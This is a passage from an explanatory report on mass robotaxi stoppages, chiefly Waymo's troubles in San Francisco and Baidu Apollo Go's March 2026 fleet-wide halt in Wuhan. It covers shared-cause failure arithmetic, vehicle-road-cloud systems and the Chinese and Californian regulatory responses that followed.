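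Neither event tested the blackout fixes directly, because neither began with dead traffic signals. Marking a region as blacked out doesn't help a car in a crowd or in front of a flood. The more general problem recurred, with many cars meeting the same difficulty and too few people to help them. Waymo has fixed the trigger it knew about, but new emergencies can trigger the same problem.

The flood also shows how a cautious choice for one car can be the wrong one for traffic as a whole. Earlier in 2026, a fault had let Waymo's cars drive into deep water in San Antonio, Texas. Stopping short of the water protects a car's passenger, but on Oak Street it also blocked the shallowest lane for everyone else.

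Five days later Waymo took the simpler step of pausing its Bay Area service before bad weather arrived. With another storm and very high tides on the way, it stopped service at 4 am on Monday 23 November, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. In December 2025 Waymo had taken almost an hour to suspend service after requests surged. Withdrawing early is probably the most reliable remedy available now, but it works only for predictable emergencies, not earthquakes or substation fires. It will also cause more harm if people come to depend on robotaxis to get home in a storm.

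That month the state also banned Waymo from California's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into the same closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the ban took effect on 11 November. It will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Cars that run the same software can easily make the same mistake, like the one on Highway 101.

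### A good crash record and a bad evening

Waymo's cars still appear to have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driverless travel with human driving in the same areas. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure has a wide margin of error, and the researchers work for Waymo, but the difference is too large to dismiss. At the March hearing, Waymo gave a similar figure for San Francisco alone, an 88 percent reduction in serious crashes.

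An evening like 20 December barely changes the number of collisions per mile, because a car that stands at a junction for fifteen minutes adds no miles and usually no collisions. If a patient comes to harm because an ambulance is 40 minutes late, the crash record of the car that was in the way doesn't include that harm. The stoppages don't cast doubt on the crash figures, since the cars can be safer than human drivers on almost every trip and still make an emergency worse. This is partly because the caution that prevents collisions also makes them stop.

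Crashes are scattered through the year and an average describes them well, but stoppages bunch together in the few hours when a city most needs its streets clear, so a low yearly average would offer little reassurance. One measure to report alongside the crash rate might be the number of minutes for which stopped cars block a traffic lane, with the worst hours listed separately. During the blackout, 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each added up to at least 53 hours. Because Waymo keeps the details confidential, the city does not know for how much of that time the cars were obstructing anyone.

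## Wuhan, March 2026: about a hundred robotaxis stopping together

A little over three months after the San Francisco blackout, a second robotaxi fleet stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China, this time with no reported power cut. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police began receiving reports of cars blocking the roads at 8:57 pm on Tuesday 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

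Some of the cars stopped on ring roads, which AP (2026) describes as elevated roads without traffic lights, designed to move traffic quickly. Passengers were in a middle lane with vehicles passing on both sides. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported that other cars stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing.

### Calls for help

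Passengers could open the doors from the inside, but getting out could mean walking across fast traffic. A 26-year-old livestreamer named Luka, whose car had stopped on an expressway, tried to reach customer service more than a dozen times over 30 minutes before anyone answered. The agent asked him to stay in the car. An hour in, he rang the police, and they got somebody to move the car out of danger, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026).

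FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger who waited ten minutes for staff, then pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. After hearing that there was a network fault, the passenger walked away. By contrast, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that one passenger said the system kept cutting off his SOS calls, and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before getting through.

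When City News Service asked customer service about the stoppage, a representative denied knowing of any wider fault and offered to look into it only if given a vehicle number (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, 2026). Agents who see one car at a time may be slow to realise that a whole fleet has stopped.

### What failed

The police, the press and Baidu have given accounts that differ in detail and in how much evidence supports them.

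| | Police | Press | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars affected | At least 100, according to a traffic officer | 80 to 100, or more than 100 | No figure |
| Cause | System failure (preliminary finding) | Lost link to the cloud, which made the cars stop where they were | No public explanation; some passengers heard of a network fault |
| Harm | No injuries | Rear-end collisions; passengers stuck for up to two hours | No public account |

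The figure of 100 comes from a video of the officer published by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), though AP attributes a similar number to the police statement. Baidu operates hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan, so many may have kept going or been off the road. The evidence for the collisions includes online videos mentioned in Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

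The lost data link is the most detailed explanation. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days after the stoppage, presents it as fact but names no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a driving software failure, because so many cars had stopped at once. That reasoning points to a shared cause, but a faulty update or map could also stop many cars together. Apollo Go had suspended its Wuhan service in August 2024 over a map fault.

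The passengers' accounts give the link theory some support. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, heard an automated message giving a "network issue" as the cause. His car left the main carriageway after the SOS system responded, so it could evidently still move, whether its own software or a person was driving. Passengers could also phone for help, so a general failure of the mobile network seems unlikely. The fault was more probably in Baidu's own servers or in the cars' connection to them.

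Wuhan's transport bureau announced on 2 April that it was investigating and would publish its findings. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

### Independent faults and a shared one

Suppose each of 100 cars has a probability of 0.001 of stopping on a given evening, independently of the others. The probability that all of them stop is 0.001¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Now suppose that the cars themselves never fail but all depend on one service, which has the same 0.001 probability of failing on a given evening. All 100 cars then stop together on one evening in 1,000, or about once every three years.

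| | Independent faults | One shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stopped cars per evening | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Evenings with at least one stopped car | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Evenings with two or more | About 1 in 215 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Evenings with all 100 | 1 in 10³⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

Both fleets average the same number of stops per year, so a regulator who looked only at that average could not tell them apart. Most of the time, the fleet with the shared service would look more reliable, because years could pass without a stop.

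Real fleets have both kinds of fault. In reliability engineering, the beta factor is the share of a unit's failures that come from causes it shares with other units. If the beta factor is 10 percent and each car has a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day, the daily probability of a shared-cause failure is 0.0001, and the whole fleet stops about once in 27 years. Making each car's own parts more reliable would hardly change that figure.

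A backup for the shared service helps only when the two don't fail together. If each has a 0.001 probability of failing on a given evening, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one evening in a million. If 5 percent of failures affect both, perhaps because engineers install the same faulty update on each, the probability is at least 0.05 × 0.001, or one evening in 20,000, which is 50 times as high.

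Another approach is to design the cars to cope when the service fails. If each car could reach the roadside by itself in 99 percent of cases, losing the service would leave an average of one car in a traffic lane instead of 100.

### Stopping one car and stopping a hundred

For a single car with an unknown fault, stopping in its lane can be the least bad choice. Its sensors may be wrong, so moving across traffic towards the roadside could cause a crash. On a slow street, drivers behind usually have time to see the stopped car and go round it.

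Drivers have much less time on a ring road. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard (7 m/s²) needs about 69 metres to stop. If a van hides the stopped robotaxi until the same driver is 50 metres away, and the driver brakes without swerving, the car hits the robotaxi at about 58 km/h.

The danger also grows faster than the number of stopped cars, because they share the same rescue crews. Suppose a crew normally reaches a stopped car in 15 minutes, but the average wait rises to an hour when 100 cars stop together. The hundred cars then spend a total of 6,000 minutes in traffic, 400 times as long as one car stopped alone, so other drivers have roughly 400 times as much opportunity to hit one. Once a jam forms behind the cars, collisions become less severe, but the crews have more trouble getting through. Detours may be blocked as well, since 数智研究社 reports stopped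 cars on both the Second and Third Ring Roads.

Zhu told Wang that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. That would be reasonable to expect if the cars had lost only their connection, because their cameras, steering and brakes work without it. Engineers can program a car to respond differently to a lost connection than to blinded sensors. A car on an elevated road with no hard shoulder might need to continue to the next exit.

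### Sharing the driving with the road and a city's computers

China is meanwhile building what its planners call vehicle-road-cloud integration, in which roadside sensors and a city's computers share the work of driving with the car. It is the closest existing system to the connected roads and traffic-control layer that Xu and colleagues describe.

Cameras and radars at a junction detect cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A roadside computer combines their readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a radio transmits the list directly to nearby cars. The data also go to a city cloud, where central computers combine them with signal timings and data from other junctions. The cloud can then adjust signals or recommend speeds and routes. Cars send back their own positions and speeds.

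Urgent warnings go by direct radio to reduce delay. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, but 7 metres if a message takes half a second to pass through a distant server. Cloud servers are better suited to slower decisions, such as how long to keep a signal green.

Roadside sensors are useful mainly because they can detect what a car cannot, such as a child behind a parked bus. Li Keqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, counts physical blind spots among the main technical obstacles to large-scale automated driving, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Roadside sensors also partly make up for the shortage of vehicles with radios. If 30 percent of cars have one, warnings sent from car to car work for only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of pairs. A roadside unit can warn all of the 30 percent about any road user it detects, including cyclists and old cars with no radio.

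In July 2024 five Chinese ministries chose 20 cities and city groups as pilots, including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Wuhan. Shanghai has since built a digital twin (a computer model of the whole city) and introduced a service that exchanges data with ordinary production cars on its expressways, according to *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025 年度）* (2026), the annual report of the city's working group on connected cars. The central government's industry plan for 2026–2030 calls for more integration of this kind. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists standards for roadside computers and radios, and a draft rule that would reportedly require direct radio in commercial vehicles, but there is no general requirement for private cars.

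Nobody seems to have published measurements from the pilot cities of how many crashes or how much delay the system prevents. Cities install the equipment junction by junction, so they could compare junctions that have it with similar ones that don't have it yet.

Whether a network makes a car safer depends largely on whether the car can manage without it. Suppose the car's own system and the network each fail on one trip in 1,000, independently. If either is enough to complete the trip safely, the car gets into trouble only when both fail, on one trip in a million. If the car needs both, it gets into trouble on about one trip in 500, which is about twice as often as with no network at all.

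Cars that carry all the sensors and computing they need avoid this dependence in principle, but they cannot see around corners. They may also depend on outside help in other ways, as Waymo's cars did when they waited for remote assistants during the San Francisco blackout. Roadside sensors would not necessarily have helped there, since they also need electricity.

Baidu has not explained how far Apollo Go's cars depend on outside systems. Wuhan is a pilot city, but nothing published links the stoppage to the city's roadside sensors or cloud. The cloud that press accounts mention appears to be Baidu's own back-end system, which connects the cars to remote staff. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argues that such centralised systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns.

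If the press accounts are right, the cars may have been able to see and steer without the link, and stopped because engineers had designed them to drive only while connected. There can be a good reason for this design, since several Chinese cities require remote safety officers to supervise driverless cars, and a car that loses its connection loses its supervisor. Shanghai's rules of October 2026 set a default of one officer per car and allow up to three cars per officer with approval, compared with about 43 cars per assistant at Waymo. At three cars each, 100 cars would need 34 officers, but none of them could help a car they could not reach. A rule meant to keep people in charge can therefore make many cars stop together during an outage, if each car stops wherever it is when it loses contact.

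Chongqing's new law on connected cars includes remote takeover through a cloud platform, much like the backup that Xu, Gao and Ge proposed. But remote takeover would also fail if the link to the platform failed.

### New permits stop, and some cars return

Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on 1 April. On 14 April, three national ministries told local authorities to check their road-testing programmes and strengthen their emergency response, as CGTN (2026) reported. By the end of the month, the government had also suspended new licences for driverless cars and barred companies from adding them to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Baidu's shares fell 3.9 percent.

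The suspension also affected Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026). It was broader than California's 2023 suspension, which covered only Cruise. This was defensible while the cause was unknown, because rival fleets might have had the same weakness.

*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the authorisations were in force again by 23 July. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, but only in the Economic Development Zone and the districts of Caidian and Hanyang. FintecDaily described this as a cautious trial on simpler suburban roads, away from the crowded centre. Some users in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

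On 18 August Apollo Go updated its terms of service to list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. The terms do not help other drivers who come up behind a stopped robotaxi, since they have not agreed to them.

A draft revision of China's road traffic law, published for comment on 28 August, would put more responsibility on manufacturers. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, its maker or importer would be responsible for the violation unless it could prove that the automated driving was not involved. Authorities could also suspend a system that posed a risk to road safety.

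### China's mandatory safety standard

China had a voluntary standard for automated driving when the cars stopped in Wuhan. Its first mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The industry ministry released the near-final draft for a week of public comment in June 2026, and the government issued the standard on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The national standard requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a "qualified and attentive human driver", as translated in The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* (2026). It also specifies when and how a car must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, according to *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a report by 央视新闻, the news service of China's state broadcaster.

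The June draft addressed the suspected cause of the Wuhan stoppage. According to 数智研究社's paraphrase, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must use its own systems to carry out a reasonable control strategy and must not leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode reported that the final text also covers remote assistance.

A manufacturer would find it hard to defend stopping in the lane of a ring road as a reasonable strategy, because an attentive driver whose phone loses its signal keeps driving. Testers could cut one car's connection in moving traffic on a test track and see whether the car reaches a safe place. If the press accounts are right, that test would reveal much of what went wrong in Wuhan, even though the harm came from many cars stopping at once.

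A test of one car would not show how often the shared service fails or whether the company could rescue a whole fleet. The standard also requires inspectors to review the manufacturer's safety management and its safety file for the product, and that review would be a good time to look for shared weaknesses.

Shanghai's October rules require a company to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. If cars failed independently, with an average of one stop every ten evenings, one or two crews could easily meet that limit. If 100 cars stopped together and each crew could reach only one in time, the company would need 100 crews. Few companies would keep that many on call, so it is probably cheaper to build cars that can leave the road without help.

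Regulators also plan a mandatory standard for reporting safety events to a national platform. Drafting formally began on 30 September 2026 and should take about 18 months.
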